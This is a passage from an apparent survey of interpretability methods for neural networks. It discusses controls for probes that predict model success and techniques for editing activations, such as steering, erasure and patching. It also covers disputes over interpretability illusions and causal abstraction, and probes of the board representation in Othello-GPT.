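In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested how much of a probe's accuracy at predicting success comes from recognising hard questions. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs the same layers several times for each token. Kirin probed its activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic problems, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether an attempt would succeed with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the generated tokens.

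For a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added facts about the question to the baseline, such as its length and the number of logical steps it required. The baseline then reached 0.681, close to the probe's 0.683. Using both gave 0.734, but the 95 per cent interval for this improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109. Question difficulty could therefore account for much of the probe's apparent success.

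When Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe ranked the correct one higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs, so differences between questions could not account for all of the probe's accuracy. But a simple text classifier that read the same 48 tokens ranked 75 per cent of these pairs correctly.

In a later check on 237 pairs, the probe correctly ranked 76 per cent of those in which the wrong attempt stated its answer first, but only 52 per cent of the others. It may have been picking up early signs that the model was rushing to an answer. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but the attempts can still differ in ways unrelated to the variable of interest.

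### Confidence after an answer

A success probe might also detect the model's own assessment of its answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues studied this in Gemma 3 27B with general-knowledge questions (*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, 2026). They showed the model its earlier answer, asked whether it was correct, and then let the model answer again. Their probes read the activations at the line break right after the earlier answer, before the request to check it.

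Among wrong answers, the probe predicted which ones the model would reject with an AUC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of stated confidence and other outputs. When the model replaced a wrong answer, another probe predicted whether the replacement would be correct with an AUC of 0.614, while the outputs did no better than chance. This modest result suggests that the activations contain some information about whether the model can correct a mistake, but it doesn't identify what the model got right or wrong when it first answered.

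### Controlling for position in a chain of reasoning

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed for whether activations from a model's reasoning can help it answer correctly without writing out the reasoning. They had two models solve problems from 25 tasks step by step. They then copied the activations at each token into a run where the prompt asked for only the answer. They labelled those activations "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

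Linear probes predicted these labels on new questions with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the answer can be recovered more often from earlier activations than from later ones, so a probe might succeed by detecting only how far the reasoning has progressed.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls to test whether position explains the probes' success. In the first, they gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Selectivity, the probe's AUC on the real labels minus its AUC on the control labels, was 0.221 for Llama and 0.197 for Qwen. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position kept its share of recovering activations. A probe could then beat chance only by learning which positions recover more often. Selectivity against this control was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen,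 so position does not explain most of the probes' success.

These controls do not account for question difficulty, because the second one shuffles labels between questions. A probe that recognised easy questions, whose activations may recover the answer more often, would also beat the shuffled-label control. To control for difficulty, one could measure how well the probe separates activations that recover the answer from those that fail to within the same question. Across the 25 tasks, a probe's AUC also never correlated significantly with the model's accuracy.

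### When the activations are right and the answer is wrong

Probes can recover the correct value even on items that the model gets wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that identified the right value from about 50 candidates in 73.9 per cent of cases where the model had named a wrong one. The paper interprets this as evidence that the information was present but not used.

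In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes predicted the correct result of a sum with over 90 per cent accuracy, even when the model's answer was wrong. According to the paper, the probes could have learned to do the arithmetic themselves, but more plausibly they refined partial, noisy information about the result. If so, the model may never have had the exact answer in a usable form.

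Looking only at errors can also mislead. If a question has two possible answers, the correct one is always the opposite of the model's wrong one, so a probe trained only on errors could read the answer the model is about to give and reverse it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use an information-theoretic counterexample to show that errors alone are not enough to infer that a model has discarded information before its output. They also found that, on the errors of fully or nearly trained models, decoders that used the model's final activations had no detectable advantage over decoders that used only its scores for the candidate answers.

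Sometimes the model's output reflects the variable, but a bias towards one answer hides it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from logical premises. The model answered yes to all 1,200 questions, though the correct answer to half of them was no. A probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

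The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. The difference was generally larger for valid conclusions, but "yes" also scored higher than "no" for every invalid one. Changing the threshold for answering "yes" raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, without using the probe.

In this case, the model's answer was right whenever the conclusion was valid and wrong whenever it was not, regardless of the probe's reading. A test that checks only whether the model was right could miss the link between the variable and the output, so the decoded value is worth comparing with the model's probabilities as well as its final answers.

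A model may also have the right information and fail to combine it. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) tested vision-language models on problems that required choosing the one valid set of items. Probes could predict whether an item belonged in the set more readily than whether the model's whole answer would be correct.

### Errors that follow the decoded value

If a variable is necessary for success but other steps can still go wrong, a bad value should predict failure more reliably than a good value predicts success. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern for parts of a network rather than for a decoded variable. The researchers identified the 1 per cent of units that most affected each model's answers to sums written in digits, then measured how much the same units contributed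 when the sums were written in words.

The models almost always got the written sums wrong when these units contributed little, and were more likely to be right, though they still often failed, when the units contributed a lot. In Llama-3.1-8B, the units' contribution to English sums accounted for 11.0 per cent of the variance in correctness, about as much as the uncertainty of the model's output (11.9 per cent) and at least as much as trained success probes. The contribution remained a significant predictor after the researchers controlled for all of these. But harder sums might engage the units less, so difficulty could still explain the pattern.

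A model's specific wrong answers can provide stronger evidence. If the model uses the variable, then when the probe decodes a wrong value, the model's wrong answer should often be the one that would be correct for that value. Difficulty can explain why the probe and the model both fail, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would make the same mistake.

In the cups test, researchers could probe for the ball's position after the fifth of six swaps. Suppose the ball is at A, the probe reads B, and the last swap exchanges B and C. The correct answer is A, but a model that represents the ball as being at B should answer C. In a decoder-only model, activations at the end of the fifth swap cannot depend on the sixth, so the probe cannot simply be reading the model's final answer.

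For texts where the probe is wrong, the possible explanations predict different answers. These percentages are illustrative:

| Explanation | Correct answer | Answer that fits the decoded place | Remaining answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the decoded place | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| The probe's errors are unrelated to the model's | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| The text is hard and the model guesses | 33% | 33% | 33% |

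A yes-or-no question would be much less informative, because it has only one wrong answer. Even with three places, the probe and the model might make the same mistake because both rely on a shortcut, such as assuming the ball is still where it started. Researchers should therefore compare the model's wrong answers with the predictions of the simple rules from the dataset audit, especially on texts where those rules and the decoded place predict different answers.

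If the wrong answers still follow the decoded place, difficulty and the known shortcuts are unlikely to explain the match. But an earlier mistake, such as misreading the second swap, could affect both the decoded place and the answer through separate routes. The errors would then match the decoded place perfectly even though the model never used it. To rule this out, researchers have to change the encoded place while leaving the text and the earlier computation alone. Changing a probe's reading doesn't always change behaviour. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) found that steering along a difficulty probe's direction didn't change the length of a model's reasoning.

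## Changing the variable inside the model

In the cups example, the ball is at A after the fifth swap, and the last swap exchanges B and C. If a researcher changes the encoded place from A to B before the last swap, a model that uses the encoding should answer C. An edit that only pushed the model towards the word "B" would produce B, and an edit that only damaged the model would produce a mixture of answers.

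### Three ways to edit activations

The simplest edit adds a direction to the activations:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

Here *h* is the vector of activations at one layer and token, *d* is a direction of length one that points towards the desired value, and α is the strength. Researchers usually take *d* from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average activations for two values. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, instead make the smallest change that brings the probe's score up to a target α. If *p* is the probe's weight vector, the edit is

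*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / |*p*|²) max(0, α − *p* · *h*),

which does nothing if the score is already high enough.

Erasing a variable means removing the part of the activations that lies along *d*. If μ is the average activation vector, then

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* − μ) · *d*)*d*

gives every input the same coordinate along *d*. One projection is often not enough, because a new probe can find the variable in what remains. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a linear classifier, removes the directions that it uses, trains another on the result, and continues until a classifier can't beat always giving the most common value. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one step. It makes the smallest average change that leaves every coordinate of the activations uncorrelated with every value of the variable, after which no linear probe can do better than a constant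 prediction. Both methods can leave nonlinear information behind.

The third kind of edit copies activations from a second input, called the source, where the variable has a different value:

*h*′ = *h* + PPᵀ(*h*ₛ − *h*)

Here *h*ₛ is the source's activation vector, and the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the part to copy. If they span the whole space, *h*′ equals *h*ₛ. Researchers call this activation patching or an interchange intervention. The copied values come from the network's own activations, but copying only part of a vector can still create a combination that no input would produce.

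In the cups example, a model that uses the encoded place should respond as follows:

| Edit after the fifth swap | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Add the direction from A to B | The answer changes from A to C |
| Erase the ball's place | Accuracy falls to about one third |
| Copy the place from a text where the ball is at B | The answer changes from A to C, because the last swap still comes from the original text |

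### Erasing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs for predicting words. They erased one property at a time from the vectors that BERT's output layer receives. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In this experiment BERT could see the word that it had to predict, so it was right about 94 per cent of the time before any edit. The other accuracies were, in per cent:

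| Property | Probe | Directions erased | Words, property erased | Words, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

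Probes detected phrase boundaries far more accurately than always guessing the most common label would, but erasing the boundary information did not worsen BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but phrase boundaries are a clear example of information that a probe can decode and the output layer doesn't need.

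A large drop in accuracy means less when removing random directions causes a similar drop. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so removing any 738 directions destroys nearly everything in them. Removing random directions did almost as much damage as removing grammatical relations, which weakens Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that these relations are important for word prediction. When they hid the words, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67 per cent after either kind of removal, so by their own criterion this result is no evidence that BERT uses the relations. The evidence for the 12 parts of speech is much stronger, because erasing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than five.

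Erasing one property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the output layer the correct label for the erased property and retrained it. Doing the same with the unedited model raised its accuracy from 94 per cent to about 97 or 98, so that is the baseline for comparison. With the 12 parts of speech erased, accuracy rose to 97.3 per cent. It reached only 92.7 per cent for the 45 parts of speech and 73.8 for grammatical relations, which suggests that erasing these properties removed other useful information too.

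### Controls for an edit

Each of these controls catches a different artefact:

| Control | Artefact |
|---|---|
| A random direction of equal size | Any push of that size changes the output |
| The direction of an unrelated variable | Any meaningful direction changes the output |
| The same code with an edit of size zero | The editing code or random sampling changes the output |
| The same edit in the opposite direction | The output shifts the same way whatever the edit's sign |
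| The share of well-formed outputs | Damage looks like a change of answer |
| Separate probes on the edited activations | The old value remains, or other variables change as well |

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used the random control to test whether a direction determines which language a model writes in. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, adding a direction from English to Chinese made 99.4 per cent of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for random directions of equal size. Steering the other way lowered the share of Chinese characters to 0.1 per cent, compared with 86.6 per cent for the random control. The size of the added direction therefore can't explain the change of language.

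In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction the model uses, so it is a fairly weak control. A direction for an unrelated variable, such as verb tense, is a stricter control because the model may well respond to it, but it shouldn't change the language.

Without controls, an edit can seem more informative than it is. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied a transformer that simulates the Atari game Breakout, and shifted its activations along probe directions for the positions of the ball and paddle. The size of the shift correlated at 0.96 or more with the change in the model's predictions, which Zhang takes as confirmation that the model uses these representations. But a larger shift along almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random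 directions. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the simulated ball moved to the intended position.

### Checking whether the edit worked

The probe that guides an edit is a poor measure of the edit's success, because the edit directly targets that probe's score. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) therefore trained separate validation probes on different sentences. In a sentence like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock", and an edit that makes "boy" plural should not change the number of "keys". Canby and colleagues made the two nouns' numbers statistically independent in the validation probes' training data, so that the probe for one noun's number could not rely on the other noun.

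They measure how fully an edit changes its target with

completeness = 1 − δ(probabilities after the edit, intended probabilities),

where δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the edit should produce "plural" and the validation probe then gives plural a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. For an erased variable with *k* values, the intended probabilities are all equal, and δ is multiplied by *k*/(*k* − 1) so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. A probability of 0.8 for plural after erasure therefore gives 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

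For a variable that should stay the same, they calculate

selectivity = 1 − δ(probabilities after, probabilities before) / *m*,

where *m* is the largest distance possible from the original probabilities. This is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe on a control task. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the edit's selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which Canby and colleagues call reliability, is low if either one is low. These are the results for BERT's last layer:

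| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Changes the value, using linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases the value, using linear classifiers | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the value, using a linear method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so the difference comes from changing a value instead of erasing it. The low scores for erasure may be partly artificial. "Boy" has a grammatical number in every English sentence, so an erased vector is unlike anything in the validation probe's training data. The probe may therefore make a confident prediction even if no information remains. Canby and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Either way, changing the value is easier to interpret than erasing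 it.

The most reliable method also varied by layer, with nonlinear edits best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep best in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and reports perfect completeness for its own editing method.

### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze and can easily get a box stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play it and fitted several linear probes to the network's activations. One predicted, for each square, the direction in which a box would next move from there. Another predicted the player's own direction from each square, and two more predicted the next box that the player would move and the next target that it would fill. Taufeeque and colleagues then used each probe to edit the activations and counted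 how often the network's actions changed accordingly:

| Probe | Predictive score (F1) | Actions followed the edit | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Only the box-direction probe's edits had a strong effect. The next-box probe predicted slightly better than the player-direction probe, but its edits worked less often. The weak results for the other three probes also serve as a control, because they show that editing along a probe's direction isn't enough to redirect the player.

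Edits often failed when they would have pushed a box into a position from which it couldn't reach a target. The best-case figures therefore count a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping a box. This gives each edit more chances to succeed, so 82.5 per cent isn't the success rate for a typical edit. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited only one square, while the activations for other squares still held the old plan. The network usually returned to a better plan once they stopped intervening.

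### Removing features of a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues changed up to 27 per cent of Gemma's answers by removing features that mattered to both a truth probe and the model, far more than by removing probe-only or random features. Their edit subtracts each feature's contribution from the activations:

*h*′ = *h* − Σ *fᵢdᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is the activation of feature *i* and *dᵢ* is its direction. The prompts included instructions to answer factual questions falsely. Every answer after the edits was still "True" or "False", so malformed output doesn't explain the changes.

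The 27 per cent figure comes from removing 54 features. With 23 features removed, the averages across five samples of the data were 10.5 per cent for shared features, 5.9 for probe-only features and 1.0 for random ones. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the shares were 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 per cent. The order stayed the same, but the advantage of the shared features was much smaller than in the headline figures.

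The comparison also somewhat favored the shared features, because a feature counted as shared only if the model's output was sensitive to it. The experiment is good evidence that a probe's weights don't identify the features that matter most for the output, but weaker evidence that the shared features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Removing features that simply make the word "True" more likely would produce the same pattern.

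### Readable directions that did not steer

People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B and found a direction at layer 18 that separated settled outcomes from open ones, including on prompts not used to compute it. They then steered along this direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs, and compared each answer with the answer to the same prompt in a run at zero steering strength.

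Steering towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs. Steering in the opposite direction, towards "open", also raised it, by 12 francs, and the median change was zero at every strength. Without the "open" run, the small average increases from steering towards "settled" might have looked like an effect. Steering also disrupted the answer format. At a strength of −50, 106 of the 216 prompts from one source no longer produced the required answer of exactly two numbers. Restricting the analysis to well-formed answers gave the same null result.

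Walsh and Barkett also asked the model whether each outcome was settled or open. Steering should affect this judgement more easily than a wager, but it raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0. This test used a slightly different version of the direction, and some prompts repeated the instructions. The edit may have been too weak to change the model's judgement of the outcome. If so, the unchanged wagers provide little evidence about whether the model uses that judgement when it takes risks.

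*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* reports a similar result for a probe that predicts how long a model will reason about a mathematics problem. Moving Qwen3.5-4B's activations by two standard deviations along the probe's direction at layer 15 changed the probe's reading at later layers by about 0.19 in either direction. The probe predicts the logarithm of the number of tokens, so the predicted length rose by about 21 per cent or fell by about 17 per cent, but the actual length stayed the same. The edit clearly reached later layers, but the test covered only one layer, one strength and 60 problems. The paper also found that information about difficulty was spread over 20 to 50 dimensions, and the edit changed only one.

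### Why a null result is weak evidence

An edit can fail because it is too weak to replace the old value, or so strong that it breaks the model before it changes the answer. The form of the edit matters too. Taufeeque and colleagues report that adding the probe's weights, which had worked on easy Sokoban levels in another study, was not enough on hard ones, where they needed the edit that adapts to the current score.

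An edit can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. Srivastav switched Qwen 3.5-2B's output from English to Chinese most reliably at layers 17 to 23. The edit worked poorly at early layers and was also less effective around layer 12. Steering from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range of layers. A researcher who tried only one layer and one direction could easily have concluded that the model doesn't use its representation of language.

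Even a complete edit at the right layer can fail if the information reaches the output by a second pathway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy it, and the output is

Y = A or B,

which is 1 if at least one of the units is 1.

| Edit | Y when X = 0 | Y when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
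| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Erasing only A or only B doesn't change the output. Someone who tested them separately would conclude that the network uses neither, although they are its only source of information about X. Looking for the smallest sufficient part doesn't help, because either unit alone reproduces the output perfectly and neither is simpler than the other.

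When X is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output. Copying A from an input where X is 1 into one where X is 0 would therefore show that the network responds to A, while copying in the other direction would not. If the output were "A and B", setting one unit to 0 would change the output, and setting it to 1 would not. This is a reason to change a variable in both directions, and to edit suspected copies together as well as separately.

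In a large network, researchers don't usually know where the copies of the variable are. A second pathway may also be active only in some contexts. Later layers may also compensate for an edit, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the "hydra effect".

### Activating a dormant pathway

A successful edit can be misleading too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs

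0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*.

The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Now suppose *x* = 1 and we copy from a source where *x* = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two hidden values. The source differs from the original by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). The edit therefore changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been replaced. But copying the first two hidden values in full gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. The edit along the mixed direction changed the output because it turned a difference in the first value, which does not affect the output, into a change in the second,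 which does affect the output but is 0 in both the original and the source.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. They looked for a single direction that encodes the order of the names, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains P so that copying the selected part produces a desired output. They measured the percentage by which an edit reduces the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

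| What they copied | Feed-forward part of layer 8 | Main activations after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Copying one direction in the feed-forward part cut the model's preference by almost half, even though copying everything there slightly helped the model. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the next weight matrix ignores. The direction in the main activations kept nearly all its effect, which supports their view that it represents something the model uses.

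In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They show that the third hidden value in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the genuine pathway, can also fail the test. Removing the disconnected part of this value's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an edit along this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

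This calculation depends on the vector's length. Copying along a direction requires a vector of length one, and after rescaling the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. The test still can't distinguish this direction from the misleading one, which also gives 5 after rescaling. The output depends on only one combination of the hidden values, so both directions reduce to the same line. The small network shows how a dormant pathway can work, but this test can't detect the pathway there.

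Wu and colleagues also point out that the edit in GPT-2's feed-forward part made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components contribute to the answer, so one that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the final choice. The two groups disagree more deeply about what counts as a pathway. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the small network's coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one, and that the feed-forward part could contain two real signals that cancel each other, though they think this unlikely. Wu and colleagues would consider such structure a discovery about the network.

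### When a part does more than the whole

Comparing a learned edit with a copy of the whole activation vector avoids some of this dispute, because copying everything requires no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when a part can have the larger effect. Let Δ = *h*ₛ − *h*, and let *w* be the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. For small changes,

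*w* · Δ = *w* · PPᵀΔ + *w* · (I − PPᵀ)Δ,

where I is the identity matrix. The effect of the whole is the effect of the copied part plus the effect of the rest. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way.

At the last layer and last token, nothing else in the network can affect the output, so copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single direction that DAS had learned for the sentiment of film reviews had three times that effect, so the remaining directions must contribute about minus two times the effect. The usual training objective for DAS favours such directions because it keeps rewarding larger changes in the output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They found this result across fourteen models.

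Inside the network, directions learned with the usual objective also had effects at places where copying the whole vector had no significant effect. The model may still use those places, since two real signals may cancel when the whole vector is copied. But a larger effect from a learned direction is not by itself better evidence that the direction is the variable.

### Alignments that fit any network

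DAS belongs to a broader approach called causal abstraction. A researcher writes a simple algorithm, such as one that tracks the ball through each swap, and looks for a map between its variables and the network's activations. The researcher then copies the ball's position from one run of the algorithm into another to get a predicted answer, and checks whether copying the matching activations between runs of the network gives the same answer. The share of cases in which the two answers match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

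Most studies require the map to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, it can match any neural network to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that such methods can find explanations even in random networks. A perfect score would then reflect the map's flexibility and give no evidence about what the network learned.

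This is the same problem that powerful probes have, and intervening on the activations doesn't remove it. Requiring a linear map makes the test harder to pass, but it assumes that the network encodes variables linearly. Even a linear map may account for some of the measured accuracy, since Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes reach a higher interchange intervention accuracy than the network's own accuracy on the task. To estimate how much the map can achieve by itself, researchers can fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and test it on pairs of inputs not used in the fitting.

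## A complete case: the board inside a network that plays Othello

Researchers have run most of the tests described so far on one small transformer, Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it learned to predict legal moves. They proposed the state of the board as the latent variable, meaning whether each square is empty, holds a black disc or holds a white one.

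Othello has an eight-by-eight board and starts with four discs in the middle. With letters for rows and numbers for columns, black holds D4 and E5, and white holds D5 and E4. Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Suppose black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White answers with C6, which traps the same disc between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. D5 has now changed colour twice, but it doesn't appear in the move list, "C5, C6". Finding a disc's colour can mean replaying the game from the start, and the legal moves depend on those colours. It is much easier to work out whether a square is occupied, because discs never leave the board.

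The network has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

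### Probes for black and white

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, both on the trained network and on one with random weights. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. The table gives the probes' error rates in per cent:

| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
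| Linear, random weights | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear, trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| One hidden layer, random weights | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| One hidden layer, trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The linear probes did poorly on both networks. Adding a hidden layer to the probes barely helped on the random network, but it cut the error on the trained one to under 2 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board nonlinearly.

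The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that, in this experiment, a probe with a hidden layer might itself have computed the board. This is less likely because the same kind of probe could not compute the board from the random network's activations. But training may have given the network a clearer record of the moves, which would make the board easier for the probe to compute.

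Li and colleagues also split individual positions at random between the probe's training and test sets, which let positions from the same game appear in both. The probe on the random network had the same advantage, so this leakage is unlikely to explain the gap between the two networks.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. With these labels, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 90.9 per cent at the start of the network to 99.6 per cent in a late layer. Linear probes had never exceeded 75.0 per cent with the original labels.

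A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let *t* be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If *c* is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

*c* = *m* × *t*.

No weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product, so a linear probe can't turn the relative labels into colours, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues may therefore have done some of the computation, but probably only this last conversion and not the flips.

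Changing the labels after a probe fails can look like fitting the hypothesis to the data, and testing on new games doesn't correct for a search over labels. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call the encoding nonlinear, while someone who expected squared distance, because Newton's law of gravity uses it, would call it linear.

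In this case, however, the researchers had little freedom in choosing the new labels. These match the old ones on black's turns and swap the two colours on white's turns, so a linear probe fitted only to black's turns should have worked without any relabelling. The new labels also suit the game, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once "mine" and "yours" replace the colours.

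Evidence that doesn't rely on probes supports the same conclusion. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier tokens, that attend only to every other move. Some collect the current player's moves and others the opponent's. Later, in *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained new networks on Othello and on variants with different rules. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also worked on these networks.

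One of Nanda and colleagues' baselines is less convincing. Their linear probe on a random network scored only 34 to 37 per cent, far below the 61.8 per cent from always guessing each square's most likely state at that point in the game. A well-fitted probe should at least match that guess, and Li and colleagues' linear probes had scored over 71 per cent on a random network, though with the original labels. The high accuracy on the trained network should be compared with a stronger baseline.

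### How much the flips add

Garg supplied a baseline in October 2026. It records whether a player has ever placed a disc on each square, which player did so and how many moves ago. This describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour, so any accuracy above this baseline must come from the effect of the flips.

Using 1,000 new games, with each game kept in one part of the split, Garg fitted linear probes to this record, to the network's activations, and to both together, as in conditional probing. These are the accuracies:

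| Input to the probe | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|
| Disc placement | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Activations | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Both | 0.767 | 0.989 |
| Gain from adding the activations | −0.001 | 0.180 |

With absolute colours, the activations add nothing that a linear probe can use. The linear probes of Li and colleagues had been about five to seven points more accurate than probes on the random network, which could have been mistaken for evidence of a partial encoding of the board. Information about who placed each disc is enough to explain that accuracy.

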